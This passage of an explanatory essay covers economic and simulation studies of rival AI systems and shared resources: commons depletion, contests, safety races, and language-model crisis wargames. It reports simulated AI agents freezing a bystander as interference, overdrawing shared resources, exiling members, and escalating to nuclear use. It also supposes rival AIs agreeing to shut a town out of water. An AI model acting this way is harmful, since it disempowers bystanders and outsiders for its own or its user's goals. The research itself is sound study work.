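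The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They used 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to pursue the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
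| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Giving an assistant more abilities didn't always increase the harm to the bystander. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, and some of them leave the bystander alone. But the ability to freeze the bystander greatly increased the harm from assistants that pursued the user's goal. According to the researchers, these assistants froze the bystander because they treated its movements as interference. The assistants that empowered the user assumed when planning that the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to freeze it.

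Some of the harm was more passive. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so wouldn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing.

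The researchers also trained the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user did worse as a result, so a company selling assistants to users would have a reason not to train them this way.

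These grids contain a bystander but no rival AI, while the earlier ones contain two agents but no bystander. A second assistant with its own user might also freeze the bystander, or it might free the bystander to obstruct the first assistant. None of the simulations can show which is more likely.

The scarcity theorem doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the calculator, the blocker and the town divide 100 megawatts, and each wants as much as possible. At any Nash equilibrium their POWER adds to 100, whether they get 40, 40 and 20 megawatts or 30, 30 and 40.

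To see what the town loses, we would have to measure its residents' power separately. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes such a measure for games with several players. Under this measure, someone who can be sure of attaining whichever of *k* different goals they choose has log₂ *k* bits of power. If the two AIs' demand for electricity cut a resident's choices from eight such goals to four, the resident would lose 1 bit, whichever AI got the electricity.

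## Shared resources that rivals deplete together

A commons is a resource that many can use and that each user depletes for the rest, such as a fishery, an aquifer or an open pasture. It differs from a grid, where agents can block each other but can't use up the grid itself. When several users share a commons, they usually take more in total than a single owner would, because each gets the whole benefit of taking a little more but bears only part of the damage.

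The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this idea famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons, but economists had worked it out earlier. As Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) recount in *Draining the Energy Commons*, Gordon showed in 1954 that boats with free access to a fishery compete away the surplus it could have provided. A year later, Scott analysed the opposite case, a sole owner who considers how today's catch affects later ones.

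### One owner, two users, nine users

Suppose that the calculator pumps cooling water from an aquifer. The more anyone pumps, the deeper the water lies and the more it costs to raise, so each unit of pumping is worth 100 minus the total:

payoff = own effort × (100 − total effort)

If the calculator owns the aquifer, it does best with 50 units of effort, which earn 50 × 50 = 2,500.

Now the blocker starts pumping too. If each pumped 25 units, keeping the total at 50, each would earn 1,250. But if the calculator pumps 26, each unit is worth 49 and the calculator earns 1,274, a gain of 24. The blocker's 25 units now earn only 1,225, a loss of 25. Together they lose 1, but the calculator still gains, so it has a reason to pump more. The blocker has the same incentive. At the Nash equilibrium, each pumps about 33 units. The table shows the equilibrium for different numbers of users.

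| Users | Effort of each | Total effort | Payoff of each | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 900 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 99 |

Each user of a shared resource harms the others, but together they deplete it more than any one would alone. Either system alone would pump 50 units of water, and together they pump about 67. The total is less than 100 because each system pumps less when the other makes water more expensive to raise, but neither cuts back enough to offset what the other takes.

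These users care only about their own payoffs. If two rivals cared only about earning more than each other, each would do best by pumping 50 units whatever the other did, because harming the other would count as a gain. Together they would pump 100 units, and neither would earn anything. They would drain the aquifer as far as an unlimited number of users who cared only about their own payoffs, even before either rival spent anything on fighting the other.

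Some users may restore a shared resource while others drain it. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) models several greedy populations and a responsible one, and finds that the greedy populations cause a collapse if their total consumption rate exceeds the responsible population's restoration rate. Suppose the responsible population can restore 10 units a year and each greedy population consumes 4. Two greedy populations would consume 8 units, which can be restored, but three would consume 12 and cause a collapse, whether or not they are rivals.

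### When the resource grows back

Fish left in the sea breed, so a fleet that takes fewer this year can catch more next year. International disputes over fishing rights prompted Levhari and Mirman (1980) to study this tradeoff in *The Great Fish War*. In their model, two fleets harvest the same stock every year, and each takes the other's catch into account.

In their example, next year's stock equals the fish left this year raised to a power α, which is between 0 and 1. Each fleet values benefits next year at β times the same benefits now. Extending the model to *N* fleets gives:

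share of fish left to breed = αβ ÷ (*N* − (*N* − 1) × αβ)

If αβ is 0.5, one owner leaves 50% of the fish, two fleets leave 33% and nine leave 10%. If αβ is 0.9, because the fleets are more patient and the stock responds more to what they leave, the shares rise to 90%, 82% and 50%. More patient fleets leave much more, but two fleets always leave less than one owner would.

The effect builds up over the years. With an α of about 0.56 and a β of 0.9, the stock settles at 42% of its unfished level under one owner, 25% under two fleets and 6% under nine.

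In Levhari and Mirman's equilibrium, each fleet responds only to the current stock, so neither can punish the other for past overfishing. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) let fleets in the same model respond to each other's past behaviour. A fleet could then limit its catch for as long as the other did, and return to heavy fishing if the other cheated. Cave gives conditions under which such strategies lead to an outcome where neither fleet could do better without making the other worse off.

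### Colonists who race each other

Each fleet chooses to overfish, but selection can also deplete a shared resource. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes how competition among space colonists favors those who move fast over those who conserve resources, even if many colonists would prefer to conserve.

Hanson imagines colonists spreading between "oases" such as stars. A colony grows at one oasis and then launches seeds towards others. Nobody can easily enforce a claim to an empty oasis against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the first to arrive gets it. The colonists have different values and act independently. After long enough, only the lineages that keep up the highest average speed are at the frontier, and colonists who stay to build something lasting are left behind it.

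The race also uses up the surplus. If a lineage at the frontier could keep pace and still grow in number, some of its members could trade a little of that growth for speed and pull ahead. At a stable frontier, therefore, an average of only one seed from each oasis survives to settle a new one, even if the oasis launches a million.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that can't support fast growth would remain, as would a few oases that the colonists missed, so the model doesn't imply that outsiders lose everything. Hanson suggests that a wave of colonists could have passed through our region of space long ago and missed us.

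The conclusion depends on selection having time to work. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations. Colonists who made much longer journeys would go through few, and competition might lead them to different strategies. If AIs copied their goals exactly, selection would also have less variation to work on, though it could still favour some of the original lineages over others.

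Hanson acknowledges that the 1998 model leaves out property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Owning or governing a commons

One remedy is private ownership. If herders divide a pasture into fenced fields, each suffers all the damage from overgrazing their own field and so has a reason to stop. Fish and groundwater are harder to divide because they move across boundaries. Ownership also needs someone to enforce it, and Hanson's colonists have nobody who can.

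The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users can sometimes manage a resource themselves, without private owners or a government in charge. Communities that succeeded for long tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource and how much they could take. The users helped make the rules, watched for violations, and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter.

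AI agents already share resources that would suit this approach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of agents sharing a fixed daily pool of credits for using other software. Monitoring and enforceable quotas should be fairly easy when one organisation runs all the agents, but they are harder across organisations, where agents that limit their use of a shared resource quickly lose out to others that don't.

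Rules about who may use a commons also exclude people. Törbel's rules of 1483 denied rights in the shared pasture to foreigners, even those who bought land in the village. An agreement among rival AIs could likewise save a resource but deny outsiders any share of it.

Suppose that the calculator, the blocker and the town all pump from the aquifer. With three users, each pumps 25 units and earns 625. The two AIs then agree to limit the total to 50 units, share it equally and shut the town out:

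| | Each AI's effort | Town's effort | Total effort | Each AI's payoff | Town's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 25 | 25 | 75 | 625 | 625 |
| The AIs agree and exclude the town | 25 | 0 | 50 | 1,250 | 0 |

The aquifer is in better condition only because the town uses less water. Both AIs pump exactly as much as before. Someone who measured only the water level would miss this and call the agreement a success.

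An agreement like this, if rival AIs made one, could still help some outsiders. If emptying the aquifer would make the ground sink, people with houses above it would benefit from the limit even if they never used the water. Conservation more reliably helps outsiders who need the resource to exist than those who need to consume it.

### Language models around a shared lake

In 2024, most language models couldn't sustain a shared resource even when there was enough for everyone. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave five copies of a model a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month the copies chose their catches privately, saw what the others had caught, and discussed what to do next. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons, so each copy could take 10 tons a month without depleting the lake. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the lake collapsed. Two other scenarios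 used the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

Most of the 15 models in the study usually exhausted the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33%.

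Newer models generally do better when the resource is plentiful. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models on a similar lake, with five copies of one model in each run. Each agent needed 7 tons a round to survive, so the group needed 35 tons and could safely take 50. The lake lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model, succeeded every time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

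Small changes to a simulation can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four equal agents shared a pool of money that doubled each round. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o preserved the pool in every run, and o4-mini did so in 40% of runs. But Borah's rules paid each agent a share of whatever the group left in the pool, which made restraint more rewarding than in the 2024 study. In a third study, with eight agents and unpredictable regrowth, GPT-4o failed in every run unless the group had a leader. GPT-4o therefore scored 53% in the 2024 study, 100% in Borah's and 0% in the third study's leaderless groups.

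### Scarcity and unequal power

The newer models still do badly when the resource can't easily meet everyone's needs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this with electricity. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 shared an energy reserve that refilled over time. Each copy had instructions to keep its own service running. The copies couldn't communicate, but they could reduce some of their demand and store energy privately.

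All three groups preserved the reserve when their demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, their requests averaged 1.21 times the rate, and the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, which reduced the agents' own later supply. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had cared enough about later rounds.

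Unequal power can also undo the improvement. Borah let one agent, the "king", act last and take any amount of the remaining pool. GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to 0%, and o3's from 100% to 40%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 100%. When the king could also lie about the size of the pool, GPT-4o's rate fell to 60%. A model that could identify a sustainable catch didn't always keep to one. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable catch in all 50 questions of a separate test, but with a king the pool lasted only one round.

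More reasoning has had mixed effects. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones in a related game where players pay into a common fund. But in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 preserved a shared resource longer than the other models.

None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026. Most also grouped copies of one model with the same instructions, so the agents competed for the resource but were not enemies. Restraint might be harder for the calculator and the blocker, since each would benefit if the other ran out.

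### Leaders, laws and exile

Institutions helped in several of the simulations. The study in which GPT-4o failed without a leader, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), also tested elections. When the eight agents elected a leader each round, the resource lasted all six rounds in 63% of runs. With 20 copies of GPT-4.1, elections raised survival from 0% to 90%. But the personality assigned to the leader mattered a great deal. With GPT-4o, survival was 90% under a permanent leader who favoured the group and 0% under a competitive one.

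Rehm let the agents write their own laws as computer code and vote on them. The laws could limit catches, redistribute fish or remove a member from the group. The table compares a plentiful lake with one whose capacity declined until the group could safely catch only 28 tons a round, less than the 35 it needed.

| | Lake lasted, no laws | Lake lasted, with laws | Lasted and nobody starved, no laws | Lasted and nobody starved, with laws |
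|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful lake | 72.5% | 85% | 52.5% | 75% |
| Too little for five | 20% | 25% | 0% | 2.5% |

The benefit in the plentiful lake is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the scarce lake, laws made little difference. The agents often proposed removing members, which would have reduced demand, but almost always voted against removal when the ballot named the members who would be removed.

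Support for the removal depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. In a separate test, the same exile law won 8% of votes when it named an immediate victim and 55% when it postponed the removal until a future crisis. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so they hadn't overlooked it.

Exiling an agent helps save the lake but shuts that agent out of it. A run can still succeed under Rehm's measure of survival without starvation if agents are exiled. When the agents could reason at greater length, 11 of 40 runs in the scarce lake succeeded, all by exiling members. When the group instead began with 100 units of savings, 11 of 40 runs also succeeded, but in ten of them all five agents stayed to the end.

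## Arms races: effort that rivals spend against each other

Fleets that share a fishery harm each other as a side effect of catching fish. Rivals can also spend resources purely to beat each other. For example, the blocker builds tools to break into the calculator's machines, and the calculator builds defences. Economists call this a contest. Every side uses up resources to compete, and the losers don't get theirs back.

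The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out its main results. Suppose the calculator and the blocker compete for a power station worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending:

chance of winning = own spending ÷ total spending

At the Nash equilibrium, each rival spends 25 and wins half the time, for an expected net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. If one rival raised its spending to 30 while the other stayed at 25, its chance of winning would rise to about 55%, but its expected net gain would fall to 24.5. Cutting its spending to 20 would also leave it slightly worse off. If both spent only 1, each would still win half the time, and its expected net gain would be 49.

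With *n* equal rivals, total spending is 100 × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

A larger prize also attracts more rivals. In Corchón's version, agents keep entering the contest until it pays no better than productive work. If productive work pays 4, a prize of 100 attracts five rivals, who spend 80 in total, and a prize of 400 attracts ten, who spend 360.

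Total spending also depends on how decisive the contest is, meaning how much outspending a rival improves the chance of winning. Tullock's model represents this by raising each side's spending to a power *m*. A rival that spends twice as much as its opponent wins 67% of the time if *m* is 1 and 80% if *m* is 2. Two equal rivals spend 50 in total in the first case and the full 100 in the second. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that when *m* is 2 or more, total spending equals the value of the prize however many rivals there are. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), when rivals move one after another, just a few of them can together spend nearly the prize's full value even in a less decisive contest.

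### Producing or fighting

The rivals in Tullock's model fight over a prize that already exists. In the economist Jack Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991), rivals must also produce what they fight over. Each side divides its resources between production, which determines their joint income, and fighting, which determines how they share it.

Suppose each side has 100 units of resources and their joint income equals the total they put into production. At equilibrium, each spends a fraction *m* ÷ (1 + *m*) of its resources on fighting, which is a third if *m* is 0.5, half if *m* is 1, and two-thirds if *m* is 2. Their joint income, which would be 200 without fighting, falls to 133, 100 and 67 respectively. They split it equally in every case, so neither gains from the extra fighting.

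The paradox in Hirshleifer's title is that poorer rivals often gain on richer ones. If one side has 200 units of resources, the other has 100, and *m* is 1, each puts 75 units into fighting. The poorer side spends three-quarters of its resources on fighting and gets half the income. It spends a larger share than the richer side because it would otherwise produce little and lose most of it. In this example, the richer side gets more than half the income only if *m* is above 2.

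So a weaker AI might be able to resist a stronger one, though it would spend most of its output doing so. But Hirshleifer (1995) argues in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that rivals can coexist without an authority above them only if fighting isn't too decisive and each earns enough to survive. Otherwise the arrangement may collapse into disorder or a hierarchy. A sufficiently decisive weapon could therefore turn a multipolar world into a singleton.

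Fighting also becomes more attractive when winning has lasting effects. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that a rival may refuse a settlement that would leave it better off in the short run if victory would improve its position for years, and that more patient rivals have more reason to refuse. Even rivals that settle may keep arming, since the better-armed side can demand better terms.

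### Whether the waste protects outsiders

When rivals spend effort on each other, they have less to spend on anyone else. Suppose that two AIs have 100 units of effort each and can take a unit of land from an outsider for every 2 units of effort. If they spend all their effort on this, they take 100 units of land in total. If each spends half its effort fighting the other, they take only 50, so their rivalry cancels half of the outsider's loss.

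Rivalry cancels less of the harm when the harm comes from the resources the rivals use. A failed attack on the calculator uses as much electricity as a successful one, so the town loses the same power whether the two systems use it to pursue their goals or to stop each other.

The land example also assumes that each AI has a fixed amount of effort. If each AI spends half its effort on fighting, it would need to double its total, from 100 units to 200, before the outsider lost as much land as it would have without the rivalry. With electricity, by contrast, any growth in the rivals' total use leaves less for the town.

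There are good reasons to expect rivals to seek more resources. They need more when their efforts exceed what they already have, and having more improves their chance of winning. A rival also does worse if it alone holds back. In Tullock's two-player contest, if the calculator halves its spending to 12.5 while the blocker stays at 25, the calculator's expected gain falls from 25 to about 21 and the blocker's rises to about 42. If both halved their spending, each would expect to gain 37.5.

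Direct attacks on a rival's capacity complicate this. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) models players who can suppress one another's efforts. As suppression gets stronger, total spending rises at first. Beyond a certain point it falls, but the players also start to choose their spending at random. Strong suppression may save resources but make the rivals harder to predict, so it isn't clear that bystanders would benefit.

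Some contests also produce things that other people want. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) uses the term "pure conflict" only for contests that don't benefit third parties. Wars mostly fit this definition, but a football match doesn't, because the crowd enjoys the players' efforts. Two AIs that competed to sell the town cheaper medicine might leave it better off, even after using some of its electricity.

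Rivalry protects outsiders best when the rivals can't expand, when the main danger is what they would otherwise do with their effort, and when the fighting doesn't harm bystanders. It hurts outsiders when the rivals can buy or seize more land, energy and chips to fight with. The second case seems more likely for AI systems, since software can use almost any additional computer.

### Races that trade safety for speed

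In a race to develop AI, rivals can also compete by taking fewer precautions. The best-known model of this is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

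A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is:

risk = 1 − µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or zero if that is negative

When µ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 90% for ten. These percentages match the share of the prize that Tullock's rivals spend. The next table uses the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with an enmity of 0.5. When µ is 5, differences in capability matter much more than skipping precautions.

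| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, and so does more information, because a leader that can see a close competitor behind it has a reason to cut precautions. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams, so the risk falls from 3% to 1% when µ is 5.

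The teams in this model choose their safety once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when this risk is low, and keep pace with safety research out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium, so firms may go on racing even though both would profit from slowing down.

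Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and 5% if both kept pace with safety research. If the yearly risk of disaster while racing is constant, keeping pace with safety research is more profitable for both only when that risk exceeds 5%. At 4%, both firms do better by racing, even if a disaster would also destroy a town. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses, and note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared about the losses to society.

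Secrecy makes teams less likely to cut corners in *Racing to the Precipice*, but here it makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't respond to each other, so information about rivals encourages them to cut corners. When firms can respond, the same information helps them enforce restraint.

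*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that rivals will race however large the catastrophe is. The catastrophe would hurt both equally whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect the choice between moving first and letting the other do so. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each side's best choice, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Whether racing is the best choice depends largely on whether one side's restraint reduces the danger. It does if the other side slows down in response, but may not if the other side would deploy its AI anyway.

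*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which safe developers spend resources on safety and unsafe ones move faster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence of how people play a similar game. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done.

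Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. In races with three to five players, adding rivals had no consistent effect. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. A smaller model, tested separately, recalled the rules 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

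### The technology companies' spending race

The race between companies to build AI data centres is a real example to compare with these models, though the companies are run by people rather than by AI agents pursuing their own goals.

Their spending has risen very quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, capital spending was about 60% higher than a year earlier at Amazon and 111% higher at Meta, according to CFO Dive. Invezz's *Inside Big Tech's $700B AI spend in 2026* (2026) reported that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. By mid-2026, Amazon had raised its planned spending from $200 billion to $220 billion, citing the rising price of memory, according to eMarketer's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. Meta had also committed to $279 billion in future data-centre leases, 53% more than a quarter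 earlier.

The spending leaves less money for other things. The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had fallen 95% in a year to $1.2 billion.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total. It expected this to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI.

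The rivals' efforts seem to offset each other in share while their total use of resources grows. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still within a few points of each other in late 2026, though the industry's use of chips and electricity had grown enormously. But the companies mostly attribute their spending to customer demand. Amazon's finance chief called AI a "massive opportunity" with potentially strong returns. S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025) described the companies as trying to keep up with demand. A few months later, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported that demand still exceeded supply, though analysts couldn't yet connect the investment to appreciable returns.

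A company with no rivals would also build data centres for paying customers, so we can't attribute the whole $700 billion to rivalry. The spending also gives customers something they want, so it is not pure conflict.

Fudenberg and Koh write that Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to pace their progress so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh say one obstacle is each firm's fear that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

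The case shows that rivals can push up demand for the same resources without cooperating. It can't show whether AI agents would do the same. Executives answer to shareholders, courts and employees, and they set the budgets that today's AI agents work within. An agent in charge of its own budget might face fewer limits, or it might have goals that make it less competitive than a company.

### Language models in simulated crises

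*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games a random accident in the simulation turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

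Threats mostly failed as deterrents. After an opponent's nuclear threat or attack, models de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Restraint also led to losses in these games. GPT-5.2 usually avoided escalating in games without a deadline, and it lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of them. A model that seems restrained in one setting may therefore act very differently when it would lose by waiting.

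These numbers probably overstate how readily the models would escalate elsewhere. The games rewarded winning, and some scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. The accidents could make an action more aggressive but never less. The people living in the two countries were not players, so harm to them affected the games only as far as the models took it into account.

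A much larger test found less escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a single action in each of 76 crisis scenarios, varying the country and the wording. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

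When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The two studies used mostly different models, so we can't attribute the gap between them to repeated rivalry alone. But in Payne's games, the models' stated reasons for escalating were often to retaliate against an opponent or to escape a losing position, and neither reason applies when a model makes a single recommendation.

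## Competing species and the biosphere as an analogy

Species that compete for light, food and space have together put oxygen into the air, helped turn bare rock into soil and changed the chemistry of the sea. None was working towards a particular kind of planet, and most living things, unlike companies that build data centres, don't know who their rivals are. Perhaps rival AIs could also push the world in one direction without agreeing on anything. How far the comparison holds depends on which effects accumulated in each case and who was harmed by them.

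### Oxygen as a waste product

The early Earth's air had almost no oxygen. Ancient river sediments contain minerals that oxygen would have destroyed, which suggests a level below about one six-thousandth of today's, according to *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*. The level rose about 2.4 billion years ago. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) estimates that oxygen went from a few parts per million at most to about 1% of the air, compared with 21% now.

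The oxygen came from the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. These microbes competed with each other for light and nutrients, but whichever ones won gave off oxygen. They may have started producing it several hundred million years before its level rose permanently, since there are signs of brief rises as early as 2.9 billion years ago. At first, other chemicals at the Earth's surface soon reacted with the oxygen and used it up.

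Most other life had evolved without oxygen, which damages cells that have no defence against it. Biologists think the rise in oxygen caused large-scale extinctions, but the evidence is indirect, according to *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* (2024). *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* describes a modern site where the microbes living without oxygen were much more diverse than those in water exposed to air. The researchers attributed the difference to oxygen, though one site is only weak evidence of what happened across the planet. Oxygen also destroys methane, a greenhouse gas, so the rise in oxygen may have helped cause ice ages in which ice reached almost to the equator.

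Oxygen also made new ways of life possible. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* (2025) concludes that the enzymes cells use to breathe oxygen arose only once it was in the air. People descend from organisms that used oxygen, so it is easy for us to see the episode as progress.

The cyanobacteria had no use for the oxygen they released, so they are a better precedent for side effects than for rivals seeking the same means. One such side effect is the heat that both the calculator's and the blocker's machines give off. The microbes also all captured energy in the same way, which makes them more like many copies of one model than a group of unrelated systems.

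### Why trees are tall

A tree uses a lot of energy to build its trunk, and much of the benefit comes from lifting its leaves above its neighbours'. If every tree in a forest were half as tall, each would get about as much light as it does now, just as a standing football crowd would see about as well if everyone sat down.

*Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution* simulated how trees evolve when they compete for light. Competition forced the trees to invest in large trunks, so their shapes always ended up far from the one that would have maximised growth. Individual plants can also detect neighbours from a change in the colour of the light that leaves reflect, and grow taller in response. *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat* (2025) explains that such responses can turn into an arms race that leaves the whole group worse off.

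Competition doesn't always have this result. *A signal of competitive dominance in mid-latitude herbaceous plant communities* points out that small plants may hold off taller ones with harmful chemicals. The evidence from roots is also mixed. Game theory predicts that plants sharing soil will grow more roots than is best for producing seeds, and an early experiment with soybeans seemed to confirm this. But *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower* reports that the effect was absent once the experimenters controlled for soil volume and nutrient concentration.

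Trees that compete for height mostly cancel out one another's gains in light, but the competition leaves an enormous amount of wood. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things contain about 550 gigatons of carbon. Plants account for 450 gigatons, and about 70% of plant mass is stems and trunks, which makes roughly 315 gigatons, or more than half of the total. Some of this stem mass would exist without competition, since stems also carry water and help to spread seeds.

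Low plants that need full sun do badly under tall trees, but woodpeckers, squirrels and fungi do well because trees competing for height provide them with food and shelter. The town would find it harder to put the blocker's hacking tools to use.

### Warring peoples and wild mammals

Humans are a closer comparison, since people have goals, plan ahead and make agreements. Human groups have fought each other throughout recorded history, but both winners and losers hunted, cleared land and kept animals. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild mammals contain 0.007 gigatons of carbon, humans 0.06 and livestock 0.1, which makes wild mammals about 4% of the total. The mass of wild mammals is now about a sixth of what it was before the extinctions of large animals that began around 50,000 years ago, while the mass of all mammals is about four times what it was then.

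Later estimates, many of them collected in Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), are similar. The table shows live weight on land in millions of tonnes.

| When | Wild land mammals | Humans and domestic mammals |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | Almost none |
| 10,000 years ago | About 90 | Very little |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Around 2020 | 20 | 1,050 |

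The total mass of wild marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). It attributes the decline to industrial hunting, mainly in the mid-twentieth century. Wild mammals' share of all mammal mass, on land and at sea, fell from about half in 1850 to 5%, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

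These figures are rough. Santini and colleagues extrapolated from local counts and estimated that 158 land species alone weigh 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that researchers mostly count animals where they are common, and that the method implies 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every person in Australia. Even with Santini and colleagues' figure, wild mammals would make up less than a tenth of the total. The prehistoric numbers are even less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* suggests that early herds were larger than the usual estimate. If so, wild mammals have declined further and the total has grown less.

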